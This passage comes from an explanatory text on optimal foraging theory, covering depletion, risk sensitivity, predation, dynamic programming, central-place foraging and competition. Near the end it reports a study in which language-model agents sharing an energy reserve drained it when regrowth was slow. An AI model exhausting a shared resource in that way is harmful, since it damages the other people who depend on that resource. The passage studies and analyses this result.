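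Uncertainty about types also cannot explain all overstaying. Kane and colleagues found that rats left earlier when part of the wait came before each reward instead of after it. Uncertainty does not explain this, because in Harhen and Bornstein's model the value of leaving depends only on the average rate and the forager's uncertainty, but impatience does. Both explanations can be true, and people on unfamiliar planets may well overstay for different reasons from rats in a familiar box.

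### What depletion reveals

Depletion slows a forager's finds, but it also gives the forager information about the patch. *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging* (Kilpatrick and El Hady, 2026) studies a forager that knows how much each find slows the next one but not how rich the patches are. After three finds, a patch that started with 5 items yields them 60 per cent more slowly, while one that started with 20 yields them only 15 per cent more slowly. The forager can therefore infer how much was there at the start from how much the gaps between finds lengthen. Where patches initially yielded two items per unit of time, it could estimate this rate to a given accuracy almost three times as fast as in patches that did not deplete. In much poorer patches the advantage disappeared, because the forager emptied them quickly and lost time travelling.

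Depletion does not help the forager learn what fraction of patches are rich. However long it stays, each patch can only tell it about one case. If it identifies each patch correctly, the expected squared error of its estimate after n patches is about

f × (1 − f) / n

where f is the true fraction. If 40 per cent of patches are rich, the forager must visit 24 of them before its typical error falls to 10 percentage points, and 96 before it falls to 5.

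How long a forager should stay in a patch in order to learn therefore depends on what it does not know. If all patches are alike and it needs to learn how rich they are, it should stay until its patch is nearly empty, much longer than a forager that maximises its rate of gain. If it knows what rich and poor patches yield but not how common they are, it should leave rich patches early to sample more patches. Gathering information can thus explain overstaying only in the first case.

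Kilpatrick and El Hady also calculated how different patches must be for timing to work better than counting. They assumed two equally common types, one richer and one poorer than average by the same fraction, d. When all patches are the same, leaving after the best fixed number of items yields 99.9 per cent of what a forager would get if it could recognise each type on arrival. This falls to 27 per cent as the difference between the types grows, while the best giving-up time yields about 89 per cent throughout. Timing becomes better when d is about 0.24, or roughly 12 and 8 items per patch in their example. The exact threshold depends on the travel time and average richness, but the switch occurs for the same reason as in the pond example. A find means that less is left when patches are uniform, but suggests a rich patch when they vary.

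A forager that keeps track of its beliefs about the patches can do better still. When one type of patch was four times as rich as the other, such a forager earned about 95 per cent of what a fully informed forager earned, compared with 74 to 80 per cent for one that learned a leaving rule from its rewards alone. The reward-only learner did worse because it failed to find the best rule based only on the number of finds and the time since the last one, which also earned 95 per cent.

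The forager's beliefs about depletion need not be exact. It still beat the best fixed giving-up time if it underestimated how fast patches deplete by up to about 22 per cent or overestimated it by up to 47 per cent. Overconfidence about the current patch did much more harm. When the forager replaced its range of beliefs about depletion with a single best estimate, it lost only 0.3 percentage points. When it also treated its best guess about the current patch's type as certain, it lost a further 8.8 points. The forager can learn the rate of depletion once, because the rate is the same everywhere, but it can misjudge the type of every new patch.

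Foragers that are doing well can also learn too little about their environment. Kilpatrick and El Hady also analyse a forager with a fixed set of patches that regrow after each visit. If regrowth is slow, the forager visits every patch before returning to any. If regrowth is faster, it settles into a regular circuit of the rich patches it has found, and the faster the regrowth, the fewer patches it needs. The best time to spend in each patch follows from the same equation as in the worked example, where patches were always fresh. The amount that has regrown affects how much the forager gains on each visit but not how long it should stay.

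Once the forager is in its circuit, it knows those few patches well and has no reason to look at the others. If regrowth is fast enough, it stops exploring as soon as it finds one rich patch, which happens after visiting only 2.2 patches on average when four of the ten are rich. Random variation in its finds disturbs the circuit and leads the forager to discover somewhat more. Even so, a forager that maximises its rate of gain may never learn how many rich patches there are, and it loses nothing by this as long as the patches it knows keep regrowing.

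## Hunger, predators and uncertain rewards

A forager that maximises its long-run rate counts every unit of food as equally valuable, which can be fatal for a small bird in winter. Suppose a bird has time for one more meal before dusk and needs 10 units of food to survive the night. One feeding place always gives 8 units. Another gives 12 or 2 with equal chance, which averages 7. The first place has the higher average, but the bird will starve if it feeds there, while the second gives it an even chance of surviving. If the bird needed only 7 units, it should choose the first place, where it would be sure to survive.

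Average gain is a sufficient guide only if each extra unit of food adds the same amount to fitness. In *Risk-Sensitive Foraging*, McNamara and Houston (1992) explain that a forager should prefer a steady supply to a variable one with the same average if each extra unit adds less than the one before, and the variable supply if each extra unit adds more. Biologists call the first preference *risk-averse* and the second *risk-prone*. "Risk" here means unpredictable gains, not danger from predators.

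### The energy budget rule

Suppose that a bird's energy reserves at dusk follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s, and that it needs reserves of N to survive the night. Its chance of survival then rises with

(m − N) / s

If two feeding options have the same mean and that mean is above N, the bird does best with the smaller s. If the mean is below N, the larger s is better because the fraction is negative and a larger s brings it closer to zero. David Stephens derived this result, the *energy budget rule*, in 1981. Under this rule, a forager should be risk-averse when it expects to have enough energy to survive the night and risk-prone when it does not.

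The same fraction also applies when the options have different means. If the bird needs 100 units, an option with a mean of 95 and a standard deviation of 5 gives it a 16 per cent chance of survival, while one with a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 20 gives it a 31 per cent chance.

Stephens's bird chooses once and keeps to its choice until dusk. A bird that can switch at any time should play safe while the total of its current reserves and the average amount it can still gain before dark is above N, and gamble while the total is below N. If the total equals N at the start, a bird that cannot switch has a 50 per cent chance of survival. McNamara and Houston give the chance for a bird that switches correctly as the larger standard deviation divided by the sum of the two, which is 80 per cent if one option's standard deviation is four times the other's.

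This also changes which foods a bird should accept. In the prey model, a forager ignores a poor type of prey when better prey is common enough. But taking both types makes the day's total intake more predictable, so a bird with ample reserves should accept the poor prey as well, even though this lowers its average rate. A bird in danger of starving overnight should be choosier and take only the better prey.

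The rule depends on the threshold at dusk. If a bird can feed without a break, gains energy on average and dies whenever its reserves reach zero, it should be risk-averse however hungry it is. If snow or a predator sometimes stops it feeding, the best policy may be to avoid risk when reserves are very low, take risks when they are somewhat higher, and avoid risk again when they are high. McNamara and Houston conclude that there is no universal model of how foragers should respond to variable rewards.

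### Caraco's juncos

Thomas Caraco, Steven Martindale and Thomas Whittam published the first direct test in 1980, using yellow-eyed juncos, small North American songbirds. The birds chose between a constant number of seeds and a variable number with the same average. They preferred the constant reward when they could expect to meet their daily energy needs and the variable one when they could not. Two of the seven birds faced both conditions and switched as predicted.

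In a second experiment, reported in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, Caraco (1981) first measured how much the birds ate. A junco needed about 765 millet seeds a day and still had to eat 602 of them after its morning feed. In one condition, the birds then went without food for an hour before receiving 120 seeds an hour, which would total 900 by the end of the day. In another, they went without food for four hours before receiving 60 seeds an hour, which would total only 270. In each test, the bird had 24 trials to learn what the two feeding stations offered, then made 25 free choices.

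When food was plentiful, the juncos significantly preferred the constant reward in 26 of 34 tests. When food was scarce, they preferred the variable reward in 19 of 20. In 30 other tests, where food roughly matched their needs, they most often showed no clear preference.

These results fit the rule very well, but they come from only four birds, and the birds with too little food had also gone longer without it. A later experiment with yellow-eyed juncos avoided the second problem by changing the temperature instead. *Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences* (Bateson, 2002) describes it as the clearest demonstration of the effect. The birds chose between three seeds every time and an even chance of none or six. They preferred the constant reward at 19°C, when three seeds per trial met their needs, and the gamble at 1°C, when three seeds were not enough.

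### How well the rule has held up

Studies of other species have given the rule much less support. Two experiments changed how much food starlings received, and neither affected the birds' response to variable rewards. Houston and Rosenström (2023) report in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* that only 10 of the 35 studies in a 2013 review by Kacelnik and El Mouden found the predicted switch when experimenters changed the animals' energy budget. Kacelnik and El Mouden also found that failures had become more common over time, and they thought that journals had probably favoured positive results. They considered even the early successes surprising, because the model assumes that an animal already knows the odds.

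Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, defend the rule by considering how much a wrong choice reduces an animal's chance of survival. Suppose a bird needs 1 unit of food to survive and the variable option has a standard deviation of 0.33. If both options average 1.1 units, choosing the variable one lowers the bird's chance of survival by 38 percentage points. The reduction is about 6 points at an average of 1.5 units and almost zero at 2.3. Natural selection would therefore act strongly only on animals close to the survival threshold. Negative results do tend to come from larger species, which can more easily survive a day with little food.

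This is a reasonable argument, but it makes the rule harder to test. Lim and colleagues allow a forager far from the threshold to be risk-averse, risk-prone or indifferent, so an experimenter would have to show beforehand that the animals were close enough to starvation for the choice to matter.

The order of an animal's choices is a sharper test of the rule. A bird that gambles because it is short of food is even shorter after a loss, so it should gamble again. After a win, it may have enough food to play safe. Rats, monkeys and people often do the opposite, repeating a gamble after a win and abandoning it after a loss. Houston and Rosenström point out that the rule never predicts switching away from the gamble after a loss. This pattern makes more sense for an animal that is still learning what each option offers.

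### The price of danger

Predators add a cost that the marginal value theorem leaves out. Joel Brown gave a broader condition for leaving a patch in *Patch use as an indicator of habitat preference, predation risk, and competition* (1988). A forager should leave when

H = C + P + MOC

where H is its harvest rate, C is the energy it spends on foraging, P is the cost of predation and MOC is the *missed opportunity cost*, the value of whatever else it could be doing. All four are in units of energy per unit of time. If the only alternative is to forage elsewhere and predators are absent, the missed opportunity cost is the best long-run rate (net of energy spent), and the condition reduces to the marginal value theorem.

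In the earlier example, where a patch holds 3,000 units and travel takes 50 steps, the forager should leave after 86 steps, when its harvest rate has fallen to 12.7 units per step. Suppose one such patch lies in the open, where the danger is equivalent to losing 5 units per step. The forager should leave that patch after 53 steps, when its harvest rate has fallen to 17.7 units per step and about 1,770 units are left instead of 1,270.

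To compare danger with food, we can express both in units of food. If the chance of being killed is 1 in 10,000 per step, and the forager's whole future is worth as much to it as 50,000 units of food, the danger is equivalent to losing 5 units per step. A hungrier animal gains more from each unit of food, so the same danger is equivalent to losing fewer units, and the animal should accept more risk.

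Kotler tested this idea in *Patch Use by Gerbils in a Risky Environment* (1997), using a large outdoor aviary where gerbils searched trays for seeds. The gerbils left more food behind when barn owls were present and after receiving extra food elsewhere. Gerbils given extra food also reacted more strongly to owls the following night. Brown's model fitted best of the four that Kotler compared.

Nonacs notes that Brown's condition rarely gives a numerical prediction, because P and the missed opportunity cost are hard to measure. Biologists often work backwards instead, putting identical trays of seeds in a safe place and a dangerous one and treating the difference in giving-up density as a measure of how much the danger matters to the animal. This is a useful way to measure fear, but it assumes that the animal forages optimally, so the same measurement cannot also test that assumption.

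An animal can also respond to danger by watching for predators while it eats. Brown (1999), in *Vigilance, patch use and habitat selection*, models how a forager should combine vigilance with its choice of how long to stay in a patch. Two animals might stay equally long in the same patch but accept different amounts of danger if one is more vigilant.

### Mortality per unit of growth

Young animals often have to reach a certain size before they can breed. Let μ be the rate at which predators kill them in a given habitat and g the rate at which they grow there. To grow by an amount A takes A/g units of time, so the chance of surviving until then is

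exp(−μ × A / g)

This is highest where μ/g is smallest. A young fish should therefore choose the habitat with the least mortality per unit of growth.

Suppose that a fish must gain 10 grams. Each week it can feed in the weeds, where it gains 1 gram and has a 1 per cent chance of dying, or in open water, where it gains 3 grams and has a 6 per cent chance of dying. About 90 per cent of such fish would reach the target size in the weeds, compared with about 81 per cent in open water, even though they grow faster there. According to Nonacs, the rule has accurately predicted where the young of several fish species feed.

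The rule applies only to growing animals that cannot yet reproduce, and it can fail when there is a deadline. If the fish must gain its 10 grams within five weeks, before winter, it can do so only in open water.

### Solving the problem backwards

Each of these rules deals with one complication, but a real forager may face hunger, predators and nightfall at once, and its best choice can change as its reserves change. Biologists call behaviour that varies with the animal's condition *state-dependent*. They usually calculate the best state-dependent policy by *stochastic dynamic programming*, a method that starts at the end of the period and works backwards.

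Suppose a bird needs at least 10 units of reserves at dusk. Each hour it can choose a safe food that adds 1 unit, or a gamble that has a one-in-three chance of adding 3 units and otherwise adds nothing. Both average 1 unit an hour.

1. The modeller chooses the *state*, meaning whatever about the forager affects its prospects. Here it is the bird's reserves.
2. The modeller divides *time* into steps, here the hours until dusk.
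3. Each possible final state receives a *terminal value*. Here it is 1 for reserves of 10 or more, because the bird survives, and 0 for anything less.
4. For every possible level of reserves, the modeller finds the best choice in the last hour and the chance of survival it gives. These chances serve as the values for finding the best choice an hour earlier, and so on back to the start.

The table gives the best choice and the resulting chance of survival.

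| Reserves | One hour left | Two hours left | Three hours left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 units | Safe, 100% | Safe, 100% | Safe, 100% |
| 8 units | Gamble, 33% | Safe, 100% | Safe, 100% |
| 7 units | Gamble, 33% | Gamble, 56% | Safe, 100% |

A bird with 7 units and two hours left does better to gamble. If it eats the safe food first, it will have 8 units and one hour left, and its chance of reaching 10 from there is 33 per cent, as the table shows. If it gambles first, it has a one-third chance of reaching 10 at once. Otherwise it still has 7 units and can gamble again, so its total chance is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3, or 56 per cent. With three hours left, the same bird can reach 10 by eating only the safe food. The best policy depends on both reserves and time, even though the two foods never change.

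### Nonacs's simulations

Nonacs used this method to see whether hunger and predators could explain the overstaying in his survey. Each simulated patch had 12, 8 or 4 prey items spread among 20 hiding places, and the forager searched one hiding place at random per time step. Each item gave 5 units of energy, and the forager used 1 unit per step. It could store up to 50 units and starved if its store reached zero.

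Nonacs assumed that predators lie in wait in some patches and seldom move, so the longer a forager survives in a patch, the less likely it is that a predator is hiding there. In the baseline simulation, the chance of being killed was 10 per cent in the first step and fell by about 18 per cent with each further step. Moving to a new patch used an extra unit of energy and carried a 5 per cent chance of death.

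The program worked backwards through 250 time steps, by which point the best decisions no longer depended on how much time was left. Nonacs repeated this for three currencies: survival, food delivered to offspring, and matings. He then simulated 20,000 foragers that followed the best state-dependent policy, 20,000 that followed the marginal value theorem, and 20,000 that left a patch when their mortality per unit of growth there was higher than they could expect in a new one.

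Under every set of conditions, the state-dependent foragers stayed at least as long as the theorem prescribes, and longer in at least one type of patch. The next table shows the fitness of the two simpler rules as a percentage of the best policy's fitness.

| Conditions | Survival: theorem | Survival: mortality per growth | Offspring: theorem | Offspring: mortality per growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
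| Baseline | 21% | 32% | 78% | 87% |
| No danger in travelling | 24% | 35% | 82% | 91% |
| All dangers a tenth as large | 75% | 86% | 79% | 79% |
| Danger in a patch stays constant | 78% | 80% | 96% | 97% |
| Close to the theorem's assumptions | 98% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

The theorem's predictions were least accurate when danger fell with time spent in the patch. Removing the danger of travelling barely improved them, because the forager still faced a high initial risk in each new patch. The predictions were much more accurate when danger stayed constant. Nonacs's foragers stay longer because a patch becomes safer as they use it, whereas the forager in the open patch leaves early because that patch stays more dangerous than the others. Predators can therefore lengthen or shorten the best stay, depending on how they hunt. Nonacs suggests that desert rodents should stay longer in each patch to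 avoid rattlesnakes, which lie in wait, but spend more time in hiding to avoid owls.

In the extremely harsh baseline, a forager has about a 30 per cent chance of dying in its first five steps in a new patch, so it is unsurprising that it should avoid moving. But a forager following the theorem still lost a quarter of the attainable survival when every danger was a tenth as large, so the result does not depend entirely on extreme numbers.

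The simulations explain the survey's findings less well. Many of the surveyed experiments took place in laboratories without predators, and few described the animals' energy reserves or the dangers they might expect. The animals could have kept habits suited to more dangerous places, but the survey has no evidence that they did.

State-dependent foragers also violated some of the theorem's qualitative predictions. The theorem predicts that foragers will leave less food in rich patches when travel is harder, but Nonacs's foragers left slightly more if they were maximising survival or matings. They also often left different amounts of food in patches that were equally dangerous at first. A biologist who used these giving-up densities to measure danger would wrongly conclude that some patches were riskier than others.

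### Can a currency always be found to fit?

Changing the currency can turn a failed prediction into a successful one. Honeybees often fly home with less nectar than they can carry. In 1985 Schmid-Hempel, Kacelnik and Houston found that maximising energy gained per unit of energy spent predicted this behaviour better than maximising energy gained per unit of time. Suppose a long trip gives a bee 90 units of net energy, takes 10 minutes and uses 10 units of energy, while a short trip gives 56 units, takes 7 minutes and uses 4. The long trip gives more per minute (9 units against 8), but the short trip gives more per unit of energy spent (14 against 9). If a worker can spend only a certain amount of energy before it wears out, short trips let it bring more food to the colony over its life.

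The other currency for starlings, the average of separate rates, has a similar advantage because it explains why animals usually like variable delays and, as Bateson shows, can also explain why they often dislike variable amounts. A large meal usually takes longer to eat, so its rate is not as high as its size suggests. The energy budget rule does not obviously explain this difference.

A sceptic might object that a biologist who can keep changing the currency will eventually find one that fits. Rufous hummingbirds offered three nectar sources with the same average reward preferred the one with intermediate variability, which the energy budget rule does not predict. Hurly added a second threshold after this result, to explain it. Suppose a bird needs 10 units to survive and 14 to breed as well, and that survival alone is worth 5 and survival with breeding is worth 7. A sure 12 units is worth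 5, an even chance of 10 or 14 is worth 6, and an even chance of 6 or 18 is worth 3.5, so the option with intermediate variability is best. Houston and Rosenström describe a further test, based on the prediction that a bird with two thresholds should change its preference twice as conditions improve.

A biologist can infer a currency from an animal's choices or use one that has a biological meaning of its own. The usual candidate for the second kind is *reproductive value*, an animal's expected contribution to future generations given its present state. Houston, Fromhage and McNamara use it in *A general framework for modelling trade‐offs in adaptive behaviour* to compare effects on energy, danger and reproduction. In principle, a biologist can calculate it from data on survival and breeding without looking at the choices it is supposed to explain.

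In practice this is difficult. Mayack and Naug estimated the value of food to a honeybee from how many bees survived 6 or 24 hours of starvation after different meals. Houston and Rosenström object that survival is only part of reproductive value, and that colony growth also matters in a social insect. They still see some use in a currency fitted to behaviour, because it can predict choices in new situations. But it does not explain why natural selection would favour those choices.

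Some behaviour rules out a whole class of currencies. In several experiments, an animal's preference between two foods depended on which other foods were available. Bateson takes this to suggest that animals may not give each food a fixed value, as they would if they maximised any rate that depends only on the food itself. Particular currencies can therefore fail, and the energy budget rule has failed most of its tests, though whether any result could count against optimality in general is a separate question.

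An engineer who chooses a program's currency in advance avoids the sceptic's objection, but can still choose the wrong currency. A robot that stops for good when its battery runs out faces the same problem as the bird at dusk. If the engineer scores such robots only by their average rate of collection, one that turns back early to recharge will score lower than one that takes a greater risk of running out of power.

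## Travel, regrowth, competitors and limited time

The marginal value theorem simplifies the forager's environment as well as the forager itself. It assumes that a lone animal encounters fresh patches at random, never returns to an old one and has no time limit.

### Choosing where to go next

A forager that can choose its next patch has to plan its route and its departures together. The route determines how much time it spends travelling, and therefore R*, the best attainable long-run rate. R* determines how long it should stay in each patch and which patches are worth a detour. A detour is worthwhile only if the gain from the patch, minus R* for each step spent feeding there, is greater than R* times the extra travel time. In the earlier example, where patches hold 3,000 units and R* is 12.7 units per step, an ordinary patch is worth a detour of up to 50 steps, and a patch with 6,000 units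 is worth a detour of up to about 217 steps.

According to *Putting ecology back into optimal foraging theory*, movement between patches had received the least work of the four classic foraging problems by 1989, perhaps because realistic versions are so hard to solve. Nobody knows an efficient general method even for finding the shortest round trip, which is called the *travelling salesman problem*. A bee can visit five flowers in 120 different orders, but 20 flowers in more than two billion billion.

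Bumblebees find good routes between a few flowers. In *Bees do not use nearest-neighbour rules for optimization of multi-location routes* (2011), Lihoreau, Chittka and colleagues arranged six artificial flowers so that always flying to the nearest unvisited one produced a long route. After 80 trips the bees favoured the shortest routes and almost never followed the nearest-flower rule. Rats may choose routes differently, since *Normative theory of patch foraging decisions* (2020) cites a study in which they did use the nearest-neighbour rule.

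Taking a short route can conflict with visiting the best food first. In *Trade-off between travel distance and prioritization of high-reward sites in traplining bumblebees* (2011), Lihoreau, Chittka and colleagues let 15 bees make 40 trips among five equal flowers, then made one flower six times as rewarding as each of the others for 40 more trips. A bee still needed to visit all five to fill its crop. The bees went to the rich flower first in a layout where this made the trip 18 per cent longer, but kept to short routes in a layout where it would have made the trip 42 per cent longer.

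Since every full trip brought home the same amount of nectar, even the 18 per cent detour gained these bees nothing. Such a detour would make sense in a meadow, where another insect might empty the rich flower before the bee reached it. The experiment shows that bees weigh distance against reward, but with only five bees per layout, it does not show exactly how long a detour they will accept.

### Carrying food home

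A *central-place forager* brings its food back to a fixed place, such as a nest. Gordon Orians and Nolan Pearson published the basic model in 1979. If a parent bird finds food more slowly as its beak fills, the marginal value theorem applies, with the round trip as the travel time. The bird should therefore bring back larger loads when it flies farther, as Kacelnik's starlings did.

*A guide to central place effects in foraging* (2008) finds that within one environment, a bird should often bring smaller loads from more distant patches. Suppose that an extra item is worth 20 seconds of a bird's time and makes its flight home 5 per cent longer. From a tree 20 seconds away, the item adds one second to the flight, so the bird should take it if it can find it in under 19 seconds. From a tree 100 seconds away, the item adds five seconds, so the bird should take it only if it can find it in under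 15. The bird therefore leaves the distant tree sooner, with more food still in it. If all the trees are far away, however, the bird's time is worth less, and it should stay longer in each.

In *Central place foraging* (1990), Cuthill and Kacelnik gave wild starling parents food at a constant rate, and the parents still brought back larger loads from greater distances. Diminishing returns in the patch therefore cannot be the only reason that loads increase with distance. Starlings that fed only themselves in the laboratory took the same amount whatever the distance. The parents flew home more slowly with larger loads, so the burden of carrying food may explain the difference.

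Load sizes can also help to identify the currency an animal maximises. In *The Loading Effect in Central Place Foraging Wheatears (Oenanthe oenanthe L.)*, the loads parent birds brought to their nests matched those that maximise food delivered per unit of time. They were significantly smaller than those that maximise food delivered per unit of energy spent, the currency that worked better for honeybees.

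*An Experimental Test of Central Place Foraging Theory* (Blackburn, Wiley and colleagues, 2025) tested the expectation that load size matters more at greater distances from the nest. The researchers gave wild pied babblers one, two or three mealworms at up to 150 metres from the nest and recorded whether they took the food to the chicks. Over 1,018 trials, the birds delivered the food 82 per cent of the time at the nest and 51 per cent at 150 metres. They delivered three mealworms more often than one (78 against 54 per cent), but the experiment found no sign that load size mattered more at greater distances.

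This is weaker evidence against the theory than it may seem. Orians and Pearson's model predicts how much a bird will collect before it flies home, whereas here the experimenters fixed the load and the bird chose only whether to deliver it. Babblers also raise chicks in groups, so a bird that eats the food itself can leave the feeding to others.

Parents also have to feed themselves, and the best place to do so may not be the best place to gather food for their young. Ydenberg and Davies (2010), in *Resource geometry and provisioning routines*, showed that a parent should visit a second patch for the chicks' food when this saves more loading time than it adds in travel. Suppose a seabird feeds itself at a ground 5 minutes from the nest, where gathering a load for the chicks takes 20 minutes. At a second ground, 8 minutes from the nest, a load takes only 10 minutes. If the two grounds are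 4 minutes apart, going on to the second adds 7 minutes of travel and saves 10 minutes of loading, so the bird should visit both.

If the two grounds are 6 minutes apart, the bird does better to alternate between them. On one trip it feeds itself and loads at the first ground, and on the next it only loads at the second. Alternating takes an average of 28 minutes per load, compared with 29 for visiting both grounds every time and 30 for using only the first. These times leave out the bird's own meals, which lengthen every routine in the same proportion and so do not change the ranking. Some seabirds do alternate short and long trips, which might look like indecision to an observer who knew of only one kind of food.

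### Patches without edges

A mushroom gatherer may find mushrooms thinning out gradually, without crossing the edge of a patch. The decision to leave then becomes a decision about how to move. The forager can search intensively, turning often and staying close to recent finds, or extensively, covering ground quickly until it finds something. Nolting and colleagues used the mathematics of random search to work out when a forager should switch between the two, given how the food is distributed. They compared this optimum with simpler strategies, including Lévy walks, which mix many short moves with a few very long ones.

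Another approach is to simulate foragers on a map and compare many rules. Cressman and colleagues consider such simulations more realistic, but warn that the detail may hide a simple underlying rule. A simulated forager can also have bad luck, so a low score in one run does not show that its rule is poor.

### Regrowth

When food grows back, leaving some of it can be an investment. Suppose that a bush can hold 1,000 berries, and that with S berries on it, it grows

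0.1 × S × (1 − S / 1,000)

new ones each day. Ecologists call this *logistic* growth. The bush grows 9 berries a day when it holds 100, 25 when it holds 500 and 9 again when it holds 900. Growth is fastest at half the maximum.

A bird that finds 500 berries could eat 400 at once and then eat the 9 that regrow each day. If it instead eats only the regrowth from the start, it gets 25 a day for as long as it keeps coming back. The second strategy gives up 400 berries at first for an extra 16 a day, so it catches up after 25 days.

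Not everything regrows like this. If a flower produces one microlitre of nectar an hour until it holds five, leaving nectar behind does not make it refill faster, but the timing of the forager's visits matters. A bee that returns every ten hours misses half of the nectar the flower could have produced, while one that returns every hour makes five journeys for nectar it could have collected in one. Timing is one reason for bees to repeat the same circuit, or *trapline*. According to *Continuous Radar Tracking Illustrates the Development of Multi-destination Routes of Bumblebees*, a regular circuit makes the intervals between visits more even and may help a bee reach the nectar before its competitors.

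People take account of the particular patches they could return to. In *Control over patch encounters changes foraging behavior* (Hall-McMaster, Dayan and Schuck, 2021), 60 people played a game in which they dug for treasure on three islands. Each dig on an island yielded less than the one before, while the other two islands refilled. One of the three islands refilled slowly, one at a medium rate and one fast. In some blocks players chose which island to visit next, and in others the next island was random.

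When players could choose where to go, they went to the fast island more often and earned 47.5 coins per action, compared with 45.4 when they could not. They also left islands while the yield was higher, with a last dig that averaged 48.8 coins instead of 44.4. The marginal value theorem predicts this because their average rate was higher. It also predicts that players will leave all three islands at the same yield, but they stayed on the fast island until its yield was slightly lower than the yield at which they left the slow one. This is reasonable, since someone on the fast island can only move to a worse one.

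A model of the players' decisions fitted better when it included the higher of the estimated rates for the other two islands as well as the overall average. The improvement was modest, holding for 40 of the 60 players by one statistical criterion but only 26 by a stricter one. Models in which players kept track of how the other islands were refilling did no better, so players may only have remembered which islands had been good.

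### Competitors

A patch is worth less to a forager when others compete for the food in it. Suppose people throw 20 pieces of bread a minute into the north end of a pond and 10 into the south end, and 30 equally strong ducks compete for them. With 15 ducks at each end, a northern duck gets 1.33 pieces a minute and a southern duck 0.67, so southern ducks should swim north until there are 20 ducks in the north and 10 in the south. Every duck then gets one piece a minute, and none can do better by moving.

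The *ideal free distribution*, which Stephen Fretwell and Henry Lucas described around 1970, assumes that foragers know how good each site is ("ideal") and can move between sites without penalty ("free"). *Pastoralists as Optimal Foragers?* describes it as the population-level result of individuals foraging optimally, with foragers divided between two sites in the same ratio as the food. If foragers have to fight for places or cannot tell which site is better, the ratios may not match.

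Once the ducks have spread out, a duck does equally well at either end of the pond, even though the north end gets more bread. An experimenter who tested a single duck's choice of site by the amount of bread alone would expect it always to go north.

Competitors also reduce the value of leaving food for later. If 100 berries left on a bush would become 150 by the next visit, a bird with the bush to itself should leave them. If another bird has an even chance of eating them first, it can expect only 75 and should take the 100 now. As birds strip their patches further, they all find less when they reach new ones. R* falls, so every bird has reason to stay longer and leave even less.

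### Exhausting a shared stock

Shared resources that regrow are therefore at risk even when every forager chooses well for itself. Suppose four birds share the bush with 500 berries. A bird that leaves 400 of them still gives up 400, but it gets only a quarter of the extra growth, or 4 berries a day. It needs 100 days to recover its loss instead of 25, and the others can take the berries in the meantime. The economist Scott Gordon analysed this problem for fisheries in 1954, and Garrett Hardin made it famous in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons. Elinor Ostrom later showed that communities can avoid it, for instance by monitoring use and punishing those who take too much.

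Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, tested whether agents built on language models would exhaust such a stock. Each run used four copies of one model, either GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. Each agent played a household that produced a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day and needed 10 kWh at night. It could store its surplus in a private battery or contribute to a shared reserve. At night it could cut some of its demand, use its battery and request the rest from the reserve. The electricity grid supplied any remaining shortfall.

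Together the four households needed 11 kWh a night from the reserve. The reserve held up to 60 kWh and started at 30, the level at which it refilled fastest. The researchers varied only the refill rate, which peaked at 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh per round. They told each agent to keep its own household supplied throughout the run, and warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone. The agents could not communicate and did not know that a run lasted 24 rounds.

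For comparison, the researchers calculated two optima under the same rules, counting a kWh from the grid as twice as bad as cutting demand by a kWh. In the first, a planner chose one policy for all four households to maximise their combined benefit. In the second, each household maximised only its own benefit. The table shows how far the reserve was below the level at which it grows fastest, as a percentage of that level, averaged over the rounds. The figures for the models are averages of ten runs.

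| | Peak growth 13.75 | Peak growth 11 | Peak growth 10 | Peak growth 9.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 13.2% | 39.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0% | 0.5% | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| Grok-4.3 | 0% | 0% | 35.5% | 57.6% |
| Planner, discount factor 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Selfish households, discount factor 0.95 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Selfish households, discount factor 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 35.6% | 58.2% |

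The agents ran the reserve down whenever it could not meet their needs, and otherwise kept it healthy. At the slowest growth rate, they nearly emptied it in 29 of the 30 runs, typically between rounds 14 and 20. They could have prevented this with little restraint, since the households needed only 1.83 kWh a night more than the reserve could replace, or about 0.46 kWh each.

Selfishness alone does not explain the result, because selfish households with a discount factor of 0.95 preserve the reserve. The agents' results resemble those of selfish households that care less about the future. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not conclude that the models discount the future at any particular rate, since poor planning or a failure to understand regrowth could have the same effect. More reasoning did not reliably help. At the slowest growth rate, it reduced Gemini's shortfall from 45.5 to 10.2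 per cent but made no significant difference to the other two models.

It is unclear how much emptying the reserve harmed the agents within the 24 rounds. Holding it at 30 kWh would have meant cutting demand by about 44 kWh in total, which counts as 22 kWh from the grid on the researchers' scale. The agents that emptied it used between 17 and 40 kWh from the grid on average, besides whatever demand they cut. The greater loss would come afterwards, because an empty reserve does not regrow by itself. The two optima assume that the households will always need the reserve. If the agents had known that everything would end after round 24, they should have planned to use it up by then.

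### Limited time

Leaving a patch when its yield falls below R* makes sense only if the forager can use the time better elsewhere. Near a deadline, it may not have time to reach another patch and gain much there, in which case it should stay.

Suppose a forager in the worked example has spent the usual 86 steps in a patch and has 60 steps left before dark. It would gain about 573 units by staying but only about 285 by leaving, because it would spend 50 of those steps travelling. It should leave only if it has more than about 75 steps left. An observer applying the marginal value theorem would conclude that a forager that stayed until dark had overstayed by 60 steps.

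A deadline can also shorten stays. A forager with 150 steps left when it reaches a patch gains slightly more by spending 50 steps in each of two patches than by staying in one throughout (2,361 units against 2,331). A forager has to fit a whole number of visits into the time available, so the best stay may be longer or shorter than 86 steps.

Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints*, had 34 people play a video game in trials limited to 25 or 50 seconds. Players steered an astronaut around four areas, each with five boxes of coins. Successive boxes held 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 coins in a rich area and 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in a poor one. Either all four areas were rich, or two were rich and two poor. Players knew which kind of trial they were in, but in mixed trials they had to open a box to find out whether an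 area was rich.

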